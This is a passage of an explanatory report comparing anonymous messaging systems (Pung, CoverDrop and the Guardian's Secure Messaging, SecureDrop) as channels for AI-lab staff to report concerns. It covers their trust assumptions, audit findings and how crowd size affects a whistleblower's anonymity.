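These measurements also come from databases that don't change between queries. AltoPIR prepares several large tables when it loads a database, and a messaging system would have to redo at least some of that work as new messages arrived. Still, a million one-kilobyte mailboxes take up only a gigabyte, so server speed probably wouldn't be the main obstacle to a modern version of Pung for one company's staff.

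### When the recipient runs Pung's servers

Pung's main weakness as a reporting channel, which faster retrieval doesn't fix, is that it promises privacy only if neither the sender nor the recipient is compromised. Angel and Setty say this kind of privacy is "not on its own sufficient to protect whistleblowers" who want to stay anonymous from their recipients too. They consider Riposte a better fit for such people.

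Pung hides which message a user fetches, but not which user deposited a given message. Each user's software sends a label and encrypted text straight to the servers, so the operator can record that the engineer's computer deposited a particular label, but can't tell whether the label belongs to anyone. A recipient knows which label to expect, so a recipient who also ran the servers could look it up and find the engineer's computer.

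The recipient would usually know who the sender was anyway, because they must share a secret before they can write to each other. Angel and Setty looked for an efficient way for strangers to make contact and didn't find one. The method they tried would have required every user to download every invitation.

A developer or regulator that ran Pung and also read the reports would therefore learn who sent each one. Riposte is better here because its proof still holds when the recipient runs one of the servers.

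Pung works better when the operator and the recipient are different organisations. Suppose the developer ran the servers and the engineer used them to write to a regulator. If her computer were secure and the regulator's software took part in every round, the developer would know that both used the system but not that they had been in contact. The regulator's replies would be equally private, since Pung, unlike Express, hides fetching as well as sending. But the developer could still shut the service down, and it's hard to see why it would pay for the service at all.

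### The readers of a news app

Secure Messaging grew out of CoverDrop, a University of Cambridge design. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the *Guardian* first deployed in April 2025. Most people install the newspaper's app to read the news, and their phones supply the cover traffic.

Each time someone leaves the app, it waits for a random period, usually averaging about ten minutes, and then sends two short encrypted messages. Nearly all of these are dummies. When a source writes to a journalist, the app encrypts the text for the journalist, encrypts it again for a server called the CoverNode, and puts the result in the queue in place of a dummy. Real and dummy messages are the same length, so someone watching the phone's connection can't tell them apart.

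The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption and discards the dummies. It shuffles the real messages, adds new dummies to fill a fixed-size batch, and publishes it. Each journalist's software downloads every batch and tries its key on every message.

Replies come back in the same way. Every copy of the app downloads the batches of replies, whether or not its owner has ever written to a journalist, but only a phone with the right key can read a given reply. Checking for a reply therefore doesn't distinguish a source's phone from other readers' phones.

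Every copy of the app also keeps an encrypted file of fixed size, so someone who seizes a phone can't tell from the file whether its owner has used the feature. This protection can fail if an attacker copies the file twice and compares the versions.

The channel is meant only for first contact. Each message holds up to 512 bytes after compression, usually enough for more than 800 characters, and sources can't attach documents. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips*, reports delays of up to an hour, so journalists and sources tend to move to Signal or the telephone after a few messages.

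Luke Hoyland, who leads the newspaper's investigations and reporting developer teams, told Tobitt that the messages were "orders of magnitude better" than those from any other platform and had led to front-page stories. The *Guardian* wouldn't name any of the stories, in case that helped someone identify a source, so outsiders can't check his claim about them. The code is free for other newsrooms to use, but as of March 2026 none was thought to have adopted it.

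### What sources trust the newspaper with

Hugenroth and colleagues assume that the attacker can read everything stored on rented cloud machines and watch all of a suspect's internet traffic. They also assume that the news organisation won't try to identify sources without their consent. They need the second assumption because anyone who has the CoverNode's keys can decrypt the outer layer of the messages and see which phones sent real ones.

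The *Guardian* keeps the CoverNode in a secure room on its own premises, with cameras, a separate internet line and a firewall that blocks all incoming connections. These measures keep outsiders away from the keys, but they don't restrain the newspaper. Its journalists also receive the messages, so in the terms used for Express and Riposte, the *Guardian* is both the recipient and the only operator of the server that holds the keys.

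Sources have reasons to accept this, including the newspaper's need to protect its reputation. Journalists also told the project's researchers that few sources stay completely anonymous to them, because reporters often have to confirm details such as whether a source works for the company in question. An AI developer's safety office has less need to know who a source is, because it can check for itself whether a test took place.

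Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that a future version could send messages through several CoverNodes run by different news organisations. Sources would need to trust the *Guardian* less, but the system would again depend on separate organisations not colluding. The white paper also describes plans to put the CoverNode's keys in secure hardware. That would make the keys harder to steal, though the newspaper would have physical access to the machine.

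The same issue arises with SecureDrop, which currently runs on servers in newsrooms. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version that encrypts messages end to end and hides people's identities when they fetch messages, so that newsrooms could rent cloud servers. Its main concern is a cloud company being forced to hand over information. For a reporting channel at an AI developer, this version would help protect against the company that hosts the server, but the developer would still receive the reports.

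### What the auditors found

The security firm 7ASecurity examined CoverDrop in January and February 2024. According to its *Pentest Report*, six auditors spent 44 working days on it and had access to the source code, the servers and the cloud accounts. They found seven vulnerabilities, all of medium severity, and recommended 26 other improvements. The Open Technology Fund, which paid for the audit, reports in *About CoverDrop* that the developers fixed all seven vulnerabilities and dealt with at least the main part of 21 of the 26 recommendations.

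This is a good result for a first audit, but the audit took place more than a year before the launch and didn't cover the *Guardian*'s own apps. The auditors instead tested reference versions that other newspapers could copy. The journalists' software wasn't ready, so the auditors tested a temporary arrangement that used Signal.

Some of their warnings concern whether sources can trust the operator. Staff shared accounts on the newspaper's own servers, which made it hard to tell who had done what. An intruder could also delete the operating system's logs, because no copies were kept elsewhere. The 2025 white paper states that the team logs all access to these machines, but that its members share the login details. If one of them misused the CoverNode's keys, the log might not show which one.

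7ASecurity also raised the possibility of an "n−1 attack", in which an attacker fills a batch with their own messages so that only one comes from someone else. CoverDrop makes this harder by encrypting each message again as it leaves the CoverNode, so attackers can't recognise their own. The auditors thought the attack might still work in unusual conditions. They called for more tests of anonymity and of users' ability to deny having sent anything.

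### How large a crowd a lab could offer

The *Guardian* said in September 2025 that its app had a million daily users. An AI developer with, say, 5,000 staff could build a similar module into a program they all use, but the crowd would be 200 times smaller.

In the white paper's illustrative example, each daily user opens the app twice a day, which produces four messages. The CoverNode publishes a batch after an hour if at least 100,000 messages have arrived. A million users would send about 167,000 an hour, so batches would usually go out on time. With 5,000 staff, collecting 100,000 messages would take five days. To publish every hour, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 800 messages, which would come from roughly 400 people.

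Suppose an outside organisation ran the CoverNode honestly and the developer's safety office received the reports. The office would know which batch each report came in, and the company's network records could show whose computers had contributed to that batch. A follow-up from the engineer would then allow the same intersection attack as in Riposte. With use spread randomly and evenly over the day, about one person in twelve would contribute to any given hour:

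| Messages from the same person, in different hours | Candidates among a million readers | Candidates among 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83,000 | 417 |
| 2 | 6,900 | 35 |
| 3 | 580 | 3 |

Real use isn't random, so these figures are only a rough guide. Staff who keep the same working hours would overlap more and hide one another better. A program that sent messages at fixed times from every computer would avoid the problem, as Pung does by making everyone take part in every round. But if the developer ran the CoverNode, the developer would hold the keys, so the size of the crowd would hardly matter.

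Dummy messages from a million readers may also protect the engineer less than they seem to. As with Express, they do little once her manager has narrowed the candidates to six, and perhaps none of the other five has the app. Hoyland thinks many people quite likely download it specifically to contact the newspaper, and a recent download could itself look suspicious in an office where few others use it. A program that everyone at the company runs would at least include all six candidates.
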